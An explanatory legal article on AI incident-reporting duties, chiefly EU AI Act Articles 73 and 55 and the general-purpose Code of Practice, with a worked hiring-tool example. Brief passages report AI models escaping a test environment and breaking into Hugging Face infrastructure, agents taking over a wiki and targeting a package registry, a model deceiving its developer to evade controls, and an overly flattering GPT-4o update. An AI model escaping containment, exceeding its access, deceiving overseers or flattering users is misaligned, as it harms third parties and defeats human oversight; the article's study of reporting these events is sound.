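# Legal duties to report AI incidents: who must report what, when and to whom

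## What a duty to report an AI incident consists of

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system harms people, property or rights, or nearly does. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named public authority about a defined kind of event within a set time. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had such duties for decades. Those for AI date from the 2020s and are still patchy. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that ten had no domestic duty to report serious AI incidents. Two of those ten, France and Germany, rely on EU law instead.

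The case for a duty to report is that tests before release mostly catch the failures that somebody thought to test for. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that real use produces others, and that the company running the system is often the first to see them. Outsiders see much less. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts submissions from anyone, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but it can include only incidents that became public, and some of the rise may be due to people paying more attention.

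### The parts, shown on a crash report

California's rule on traffic accidents has all the parts that an AI reporting law needs, and most of them fit on one form, the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Accident Occurring in California* (2025). (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

The *trigger* for reporting a crash is an injury, a death or more than $1,000 of property damage. Fault is irrelevant, so a driver who was hit while stopped at a red light must report the crash just as the other driver must. There are some exceptions, such as crashes on military bases. A trigger also includes how much the reporter has to know. Under the form's instructions, the driver must list anyone they saw injured, anyone who complained of injury and anyone they know to have died, so they need not wait for a doctor. A lot of the difficulty in AI law comes from this knowledge requirement, because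 a company may hear of a death long before it knows whether its system had anything to do with it.

The *person who must report* is the driver. An insurance agent or a lawyer may file on the driver's behalf, but neither a police report of the crash nor an insurance claim fulfills the duty. Deciding who must report is harder for AI incidents. One company may train a model, another may build a product on it and a third may use the product on its customers, and each of them sees a different part of what went wrong.

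The *authority* is the DMV, and the *deadline* is ten days. With a short deadline, the authority hears about an incident sooner, but the report is based on less knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports. The Forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would have to file the reports themselves, but the point still seems right. The usual solution is to report in stages. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests a first notice soon after discovery, so that the authority can decide whether to step in, and corrections as the investigation goes on.

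The *content* of the driver's report is the time and place, the vehicles, the people, the injuries and the insurers. The driver writes "unk" for anything unknown about the other party and signs under penalty of perjury. Nobody has settled what the equivalent list should be for AI. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main templates. On the European Commission's draft form, the company identifies the product by serial and version numbers and describes what went wrong and the likely cause, leaving the root cause for a final report. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, would add much more technical documentation. The OECD's framework puts more emphasis on the setting, such as whether several AI systems were interacting. Sidhu and colleagues trace these differences to a disagreement about what a report is for. One page is enough to show an authority where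 to look, but a report meant to explain the failure needs logs and model documentation.

The next part is the *follow-up*. The DMV may send part of the form to the insurer named on it, and the insurer must return it within 20 days if the policy was not in force. This lets the DMV check the driver's account against the insurer's records. An authority that receives a report about an AI model often has no second source to check it against, which is one reason CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate what a company could not or did not include in its report.

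Two sections of the California Vehicle Code provide the *protection of the report*. Section 16005 makes reports "without prejudice to the individual so reporting" and confidential to state departments. The DMV does, however, release names, vehicles, insurers and the time and place of the crash to people with a proper interest, including injured people, the police and courts. Section 40833 bars both sides in a damages lawsuit from referring to the report or using it as evidence of negligence.

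The last part is the *penalty*. The DMV can suspend the licence of a driver who fails to report, but it acts against drivers who fail to report or are uninsured only if someone involved in the crash, or their representative, sends in a form within a year. This mostly works in a two-car crash, because the other driver has a strong reason to file. After an AI incident, there may be nobody to do the same, because the person harmed may never learn that an AI system was involved.

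Schwab and colleagues pick out four of these parts (the authority, the trigger, the deadline and the penalty) and argue that if any one is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. Their model of a complete duty comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires a company to report a data breach to a named supervisory authority within 72 hours or face fines. They perhaps slightly overstate the need for a fixed deadline, since regulators can enforce a duty to report "without undue delay", although lateness is then harder to prove. Their claim is hard to dispute for the trigger, because a company that cannot tell which events count will tend to conclude that its own do not.

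### What the reports are for

The European Commission's draft guidance on the EU AI Act (2025) gives four purposes for the Act's reporting duty. Reports should alert authorities to harmful patterns while these are still small, make the companies that sell AI systems accountable for how the systems behave, let authorities order corrections in time, and build public trust through openness. Researchers usually add a fifth purpose, helping other developers learn what failed and avoid repeating it.

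Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and concluded that few systems both help an industry learn from incidents and hold companies accountable, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Other developers could learn most from a company's admission that it saw a problem in testing and released the model anyway, but that admission would also be the most useful evidence for a prosecutor. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of lawsuits. Some firms that fear litigation also keep fewer records, so even their honest reports contain little.

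The standard example of a system designed to encourage candour is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator, with some exceptions, may not use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railroad regulator copied the design, also using NASA as the intermediary, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, so protecting people who report is not enough to bring in reports. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would work for AI, because developers compete hard, guard technical details and have almost no unions like those that help run some of the aviation schemes.

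Reports that can lead to punishment also have advantages. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average, possibly because firms that expected to have to report took fewer risks.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites European aviation as proof that one system can encourage people to report mistakes and still punish serious wrongdoing. EU aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reports with a "just culture", under which people who report honest mistakes are not punished but gross negligence still can be. The rules also require authorities to remove identifying details. The paper recommends something similar for the AI Act. The comparison is imperfect because just culture mainly protects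 individuals, such as a mechanic who admits leaving a bolt loose, while AI reporting duties fall on companies. Removing a company's name from a report also does little to hide its identity when only a handful of companies in the world could have built the model described.

California's crash law avoids the problem by allowing some uses of a crash report and prohibiting others. The state can use the report to take away an uninsured driver's licence, but the other side can't use it to help win a negligence suit. Lawmakers could do the same for AI incident reports if they specify the prohibited uses beforehand.

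### Mandatory, voluntary and other kinds of disclosure

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* distinguishes three kinds of reporting. Under mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report certain incidents. Under voluntary reporting, people and groups are encouraged but not required to report. Citizen reporting is done by members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups. The paper proposes using all three.

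Mandatory duties usually cover severe harm, and they can supply most of what an authority knows about it. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, reports that manufacturers are legally required to file make up 90 percent of those in the main database of the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. But severe harm is rare. In a hospital study they also cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Voluntary channels exist largely to collect reports of less serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accordingly favours mandatory reporting for developers of AI models and voluntary reporting for downstream users. It also notes evidence of low compliance with some mandatory duties, such as the duty to report adverse vaccine reactions.

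Reporting to an authority is also separate from telling anyone else. After a crash, a California driver has to give their details to the other people involved and may have to report to the police, but neither replaces the DMV form. When a firm reports a serious data breach to the supervisory authority under the GDPR, a separate provision may still require it to tell the people whose data leaked. A listed company may also owe investors a disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an account of the event and separately disclosed it to EU regulators (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). A blog post alone would not have counted as a report.

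Sharing safety information between companies is different from reporting an incident. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange findings about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members can share these findings with each other before any incident occurs, whereas a company reports an incident to an authority after it has happened. The Forum worries that companies would share less if taking part in the exchange could itself trigger a duty to report.

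### Three ways to define a reportable event

Most laws define the trigger by the harm done. The crash report works this way, and so does nearly all of the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers harms such as death and serious property damage. Harm is comparatively easy to prove, and an authority that receives reports only of actual harm will not be overwhelmed by trivial ones. But the reports come late, and sometimes not at all. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a model that helps someone with a biological or chemical weapon. The developer can see the conversation in its logs but not what the person does next, so under a trigger based only on harm it may never have anything to report.

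Harm triggers also miss damage that builds up from many small harms. At the peak of the deepfake episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok, users generated about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. Gomez and colleagues reckon that a single image might rate as only moderately severe, while millions together rate near the top of the scale. The EU's rules on computer failures in the financial sector address a similar problem by making firms add up incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no equivalent in California's law. They found that the EU AI Act acknowledges that harm can spread at scale but doesn't set out how to apply this in practice. Their evidence comes from a desk exercise that tested ten incidents they chose against criteria they designed, so it is better at showing that such gaps exist than at showing how often they matter.

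The trigger can instead be what the system did. Public health has long had a similar rule. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a single case of smallpox must be reported. One clause of California's law on the largest AI models covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The clause applies even if nobody has been hurt. Developers can in principle find such behaviour in their own records, which is an advantage over a trigger based on harm in the outside world. But someone has to list the behaviours in advance, and AI systems keep failing in new ways.

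That clause partly follows the remaining approach, which is to make an event reportable because of the risk it creates. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives an example from outside AI. Since September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, without waiting for serious damage. Gomez and colleagues would reserve such triggers for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

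Risk is a matter of judgement, though, and the company judging it has an interest in the answer. Wei and Heim write that when American rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects car makers had to hand over, the manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One of them later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed. Narrow wording can also leave incidents unreported. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the decryption key.

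The reporting duties covered here come from different kinds of law. The EU AI Act has two, one for high-risk AI systems that resembles product safety law and one for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have statutes that apply to developers of the largest models. US federal rules on vehicle crashes and medical devices cover AI when it is part of the car or device. China's duties are mainly in its rules on cybersecurity and online content. Most other places have bills, guidance or voluntary schemes.

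## Reporting a serious incident with a high-risk AI system in the European Union

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report every serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. The provider has two, ten or fifteen days to report, depending on the harm. Most of the difficulty in applying the article comes from terms that other parts of the Act define loosely or not at all.

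The Commission's guidance on those terms was due by 2 August 2025 but is unfinished. The Commission published a draft, together with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still offered only the drafts, and no final version seems to have followed. Providers therefore have to work from a non-binding draft in which several lists of examples are incomplete.

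### Whether the duty applies yet

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the core rules on high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products in Annex I, such as lifts. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter, so on a quick reading providers have owed reports since August 2026.

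Providers almost certainly have no duty to report under Article 73 yet. The duty covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until that section applies, no system is legally high-risk. The Act's transitional rule, Article 111(2), supports this reading. It exempts high-risk systems that went on the market before the Chapter III rules start from everything in the Act except its outright bans, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use today went on the market before then.

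The lawmakers' treatment of machinery also fits this reading. The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 73 and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. The EU said it chose that date to avoid a legal gap and to match the start of the high-risk rules. An express sentence about Article 73 would still have been better, because an authority could try to argue that Article 6 already works as a definition.

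The transitional rule will continue to exempt older systems after 2027. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 stays outside the Act until somebody significantly changes its design, and so do copies of the same model sold later. However, providers and deployers of public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Most early reports will therefore concern new or redesigned systems, and providers of older ones will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

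### Whether the system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the purpose its provider intends. Annex III covers employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, among other areas, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). The Act's definition of "intended purpose" includes uses described in sales material as well as in the instructions for use. A company that advertises its software for sorting job applications therefore can't avoid the reporting duty by excluding that use in the manual.

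Annex III systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights are exempt. The provider assesses this itself. It must document the assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request, but in the first instance it decides whether the reporting duty applies to it.

An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a "safety component" of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes features meant purely for convenience, user assistance or better performance. Those features can still be safety components if their failure would endanger somebody.

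Cars, aircraft and now machinery have their own product laws and fall outside Article 73. The Commission's draft still lists machinery as covered because it predates the Omnibus. To help companies with borderline cases, the Commission was due to publish classification guidelines by 2 February 2026. It missed that date, and CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* (2026) reports that this was its second missed deadline. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that a draft of the guidelines came out around the time of the Omnibus.

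### Whether the event is a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of the listed harms. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change this wording.

The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission's draft describes it as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and treats a failure to reach the performance promised in the technical documentation as a malfunction. Its examples include misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. Nearly every AI system has such incidents, so in practice whether a report is due depends on the harm.

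**Death or serious harm to health.** The Commission took its list of serious harms from guidance on medical devices. It includes a life-threatening illness or injury, impairment of a body function even if temporary, a new or prolonged hospital stay, and treatment needed to prevent the more serious of these outcomes. Psychological illness counts if it keeps a person from significant everyday activities.

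**Disruption of critical infrastructure.** The disruption has to be serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible damage are contaminated water, a power substation that takes years to replace, and patient records that nobody can restore. A three-day blackout would apparently not qualify, however much it cost, although a death during the blackout would be reportable separately. The draft also leaves most AI systems in energy, water and transport to those sectors' own reporting rules, so this category may cover almost no incidents.

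A **breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights** is the only harm in the list that does not have to be "serious". Read literally, the clause would make a single unlawful loan refusal reportable. To avoid overwhelming authorities with reports, the Commission reads it narrowly and would require a significant interference with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

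**Serious harm to property or the environment.** Under the draft, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. Repair costs should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, though they are not decisive. Cultural value and effects on people's livelihoods also count. For environmental harm, the Commission refers to existing EU directives, under which the size, duration and reversibility of the damage matter.

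The words "directly or indirectly" cover cases where a human decision comes between the system and the harm. The Commission's test is whether the harm, in the form it took, would not have happened without the incident, or more likely than not would not have. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it and gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the patient's harm. The Commission would count harm that arises from the intended purpose or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act ties to foreseeable human behaviour, but not harm from a user's error that the provider could not have expected. A tired doctor who accepts a wrong result without checking it is surely foreseeable, so this exclusion should be narrower than providers may hope.

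DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to build a reporting procedure around them. *AI Act incident notification*, written before the Act was final, made a similar complaint about the threshold for "serious" and compared it unfavourably with the OECD's work. The OECD's definition counts a violation of rights only if it is serious.

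The draft addresses some of this, mainly by reading a "large scale" requirement into the rights clause, but that creates a new problem. The definition doesn't mention large scale, and the draft gives no number for it. One of the Commission's own examples of indirect harm is a credit system that wrongly flags one person, who is then refused a loan. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a reply to the comments it received. It had asked above all for examples of overlap with other reporting laws, and the draft leaves much of that overlap for the Commission to settle later.

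### When the deadline starts

| Event | When the report is due | Latest date after awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, general rule | Immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely | 15 days |
| Death of a person | Immediately once a causal link is established or suspected | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 days |
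| Widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days |

The numbers in the last column are maximums, and providers are not meant to wait that long by default. Article 73 also requires the general period to reflect how severe the incident is. After a death, a provider that suspects its system was involved can't wait to report until the involvement looks likely.

Neither the Act nor the draft explains what it means to become "aware" of a serious incident. The more sensible reading is that the fifteen days start when the provider learns of the harm and has some reason to connect it with its system, which leaves the remaining days to investigate the connection. Anyone who has to file should assume this reading. A provider could argue that it is not aware of a serious incident until it has connected the harm to its product, because a serious incident is by definition one that an AI system has led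 to. But the duty to report immediately would then begin at the same moment as the fifteen days, and the fifteen-day limit would add very little.

It is also unclear whose awareness starts the reporting period. Article 73 counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This could mean that the period for the company that sold a hospital the system starts when the hospital becomes aware. It could also refer only to cases where the deployer has to report because it cannot reach the provider. The Commission mentions only the provider's awareness in its summary of the deadlines, which favours the narrower reading. Deployers must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours, so the two readings often differ by only a day, though that is half the time when the limit is two days.

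A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms their collective interests across borders. Apparently, either of two cases qualifies. In the first, the breach harms people in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the company responsible is based. In the second, the same operator engages in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. The Commission adds that the event must also be a serious incident. This is not quite explicit in the text, but it seems right because Article 73 covers only serious incidents.

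### From the first report to the authority's response

A provider may file an incomplete report if it does not yet know enough, and complete it later. The Commission expects an incomplete report when, for example, nobody can tell within two days whether damage to a power grid is irreversible. But Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, so a provider could meet every deadline and still take months to explain what happened.

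After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authority, which under the draft means answering within 24 hours.

Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The wording covers only investigations, and an urgent repair isn't obviously one. The Commission reads the rule more broadly, to cover any change that could interfere with the authority's own assessment, such as updating software, changing configurations, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools or editing logs. The broader reading is more sensible, because a repair can destroy evidence just as a test can. It should not leave a dangerous system running, since the provider only has to tell the authority before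 making the change, and can do so with an incomplete report.

The authority then has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawal or recall, under the EU's general rules on unsafe products. It will often have to decide using only the incomplete report. It must also notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. The Omnibus lets those bodies obtain the documents they need through the authority.

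Providers ordinarily report first to the authority in the country where the harm occurred, but the European Union's Omnibus sends some reports to the AI Office instead. This applies when a provider built its high-risk system on a general-purpose model developed by the provider or a company in the same group. It also applies to high-risk systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for some systems, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office must pass the information on to the authority in the provider's home state, but the amendment does not mention the authority in the country where the harm occurred.

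### A worked example: a hiring tool

Suppose an Austrian company starts selling a new tool for screening job applications in January 2028. Employment is an Annex III use and the tool is new, so Article 73 applies. On Monday 6 March a recruiter at a Dutch retailer notices that the tool has rejected almost every applicant with a Turkish surname. The retailer tells the company the next day.

The Commission's examples of incidents include a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity. The company's tool would therefore count, even though it has not crashed and may be doing just what it learned from past hiring decisions. Taken alone, the Commission's description of an incident as a deviation would leave some room to argue otherwise.

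It is harder to decide whether anyone has breached EU law. EU law forbids employers to discriminate on grounds of ethnic origin, so the company has to judge within days whether its customer has probably done so through the company's product, which might take a court years. Article 73 accepts a "reasonable likelihood" for the causal link but has no such standard for the breach. This uncertainty gives a company that wants to avoid reporting its best excuse. Reporting also comes close to accusing its own customer.

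The company copies the logs and leaves the live system unchanged. It runs the old applications through a separate copy of the tool with the surnames swapped. By Thursday 9 March it is clear that changing the surname often changes the result. This makes a causal link at least reasonably likely, so the report is due at once, even though the general time limit would not expire until 21 March if counted from the recruiter's discovery, or 22 March if counted from the retailer's call.

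The company sends the report to the Dutch authority because the rejections happened in the Netherlands. If it could not tell where they happened, the draft would have it use the retailer's place of business. The report names the tool and version, describes the pattern and gives the cause as unknown. The company also says in the report that it will switch off automatic rejections and retrain the tool, and that it has kept the old version and its logs. It can then make those changes without breaking the rule on alterations.

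On Monday 13 March the company finds the same pattern at customers in Belgium and Germany. One operator is now involved in the same apparent breach in three member states at once, which looks like a widespread infringement. The company could dispute this because the Commission's examples of collective interests are the environment, public health and democratic institutions, but the argument would be weak because thousands of applicants share an interest in fair treatment. The company should report to the Belgian and German authorities, and update the Dutch one, by 15 March.

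A stricter authority might date the company's awareness from the retailer's call on 7 March. The two-day deadline would then have been 9 March, before anyone had looked beyond the Netherlands. The early, incomplete report would at least have met that deadline for the Dutch authority, whereas a company that had used its full fifteen days would have missed it.

The Dutch authority has until 16 March to take measures. It also informs the Dutch equality body and notifies the Commission. If the product had been a bank's credit model that turned down people from certain postcodes, the report would have followed much the same course, because financial firms, despite their special rules, must still report breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

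Over the following weeks the company traces the fault to training data in which earlier recruiters had passed over the same group. Its complete report includes that cause, the number of applicants affected at each customer, its risk assessment and the results of testing the retrained tool. Article 73 does not require the company to notify the rejected applicants.

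## Reporting a serious incident with a large general-purpose model in the European Union

The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's rules on high-risk systems but did not change the AI Act's other reporting duty, which covers the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. That duty, in Article 55(1)(c), has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

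Providers of large general-purpose models must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Under Article 73, by contrast, providers normally report to the national authority first.

### Who owes a report, and how soon

Only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must make this report. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on such models assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update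 it or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Because the threshold depends on training compute and not company size, a fairly small developer could be covered.

A provider has to start tracking and documenting before it knows that anything has gone wrong. Otherwise, by the time it hears of an incident, it may already have overwritten the logs that would explain it.

Article 55 sets no deadlines like the two, ten and fifteen days in Article 73, and the Act does not explain the difference. Lawmakers most likely meant to leave such details to codes of practice. Article 55(2), reproduced in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*, lets providers rely on a code to show that they comply, and experts can revise a code more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. But "undue delay" has no fixed meaning for a company that follows no code.

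The numbers are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although the Code notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents.

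### How a provider finds out

Under Measure 9.1, signatories must review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the provider or the authorities. They only have to "consider" other monitoring methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use.

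Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that watching public forums might have caught an episode in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a discussion board. The title seems to be wrong about the filing, since OpenAI did not report the wiki episode, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). According to the same article, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit a security flaw. So a developer is not always the first to know about an incident involving its own agents, or at least not the first to disclose it.

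### The deadlines for the first report

The Code's deadlines mostly match those of Article 73. The main addition is a five-day limit for cybersecurity.

| What the model led to | First report under the Code | Latest date under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate limit |
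| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code has no two-day limit for widespread infringements. If a general-purpose model discriminates against people in five member states, its provider has fifteen days to report it, while the provider of a high-risk hiring tool that did the same would have two.

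The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident", which is clearer than Article 73. If a developer reads about a death on Monday and learns on Friday that its model had given the victim dangerous medical advice, the ten days run from Friday. The start date is less clear when a provider only suspects involvement. The Code also requires a report when a provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, but such a provider is not, strictly, aware of any involvement. If the period started only at certainty, the words about suspicion would have almost no effect, so a careful provider will count from the day its suspicion became reasonable.

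These are presumably calendar days, since the chapter uses "business days" elsewhere. The limits apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the provider can cover them all in the report on the first, as long as it meets the deadline for the first.

### What goes into the reports

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the list in Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The provider fills in, to the best of its knowledge:

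1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to it, directly or indirectly;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available that shows how the model was involved;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do about it;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that somebody circumvented;
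9. any patterns from its monitoring that are probably connected, such as data on near misses.

The first report needs only items 1 to 7. If the provider lacks some of this information, it records the gap and files anyway. Item 2 may be the hardest, because the harm often happens where the provider can't see it. Item 7 is unusual for such a form, but it makes sense when the provider understands the model much better than the regulator does. A provider could, for example, suggest that the AI Office warn other companies about a way around safeguards that they probably share.

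The voluntary Code has stricter follow-up requirements than Article 73. While the incident is unresolved, the provider must send an updated report at least every four weeks. It must send the final report, with all nine items, within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The provider therefore largely decides when the 60 days begin, though the longer it waits, the more interim reports it must write.

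The provider must keep the records for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, points out that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This is an odd omission, since reports on one incident arrive every four weeks, and a provider would do well to write the status at the top of each.

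The Commission also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In the Code, signatories "recognise" the same thing. act legal compares this with the GDPR, under which notifying a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, and leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The statement should stop anyone from treating the filing of a report as a confession, but it does not obviously stop the Commission from relying on the facts in the report.

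### Signatories and everyone else

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Most of the 21 are smaller firms for which Commitment 9, the incident commitment, probably has no practical effect, because it binds only providers of models with systemic risk. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains that commitment. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, but is still bound by the Act (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, according to TechInformed, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the Commission's list.

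A provider that has not signed must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". For incidents, this presumably means having its own way of detecting them, its own time limits and an argument that those limits are short enough. If a non-signatory took three weeks to report a death, it would not miss a fixed deadline, but it would have to explain how it had reported "without undue delay" when it took twice as long as signatories had agreed to.

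Signatories have published little about their own procedures. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call, and that it could quickly withdraw a model update worldwide, as it did when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The published answer covers how OpenAI would contain an incident, but not how or when it would notify an authority.

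A company can have a procedure without publishing it. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to deal with systemic risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, matched a framework document to the Code, and it includes a section on readiness to respond to serious incidents, so regulators may well have seen procedures that the public has not. In July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety work lines up with the Code (Daws, 2026). In September, after being criticised for not disclosing incidents, it announced a new internal framework for reporting them faster.

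### Whether the definition fits a model

All these deadlines depend on the event being a serious incident, and neither Article 55 nor the Code has its own definition of that term. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading, so the definition in Article 3(49) applies. It begins with "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". ChatGPT is a system, and the models that run inside it are components. On the narrowest reading, a model provider would have to report only when a system built on its model fails and causes one of the listed harms.

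Lawmakers can hardly have meant to exclude models from the definition, because Article 55(1)(c) would then have almost no purpose. The Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals do not create obligations, but they help to interpret them, and this one supports reading the definition to include incidents that a model causes. The word "development" may also cover some events before release, though it is disputed whether the duty applies to unreleased models. Whether the definition includes models rarely matters for those already in use, because people nearly always use them through a chatbot, a coding tool or some other system.

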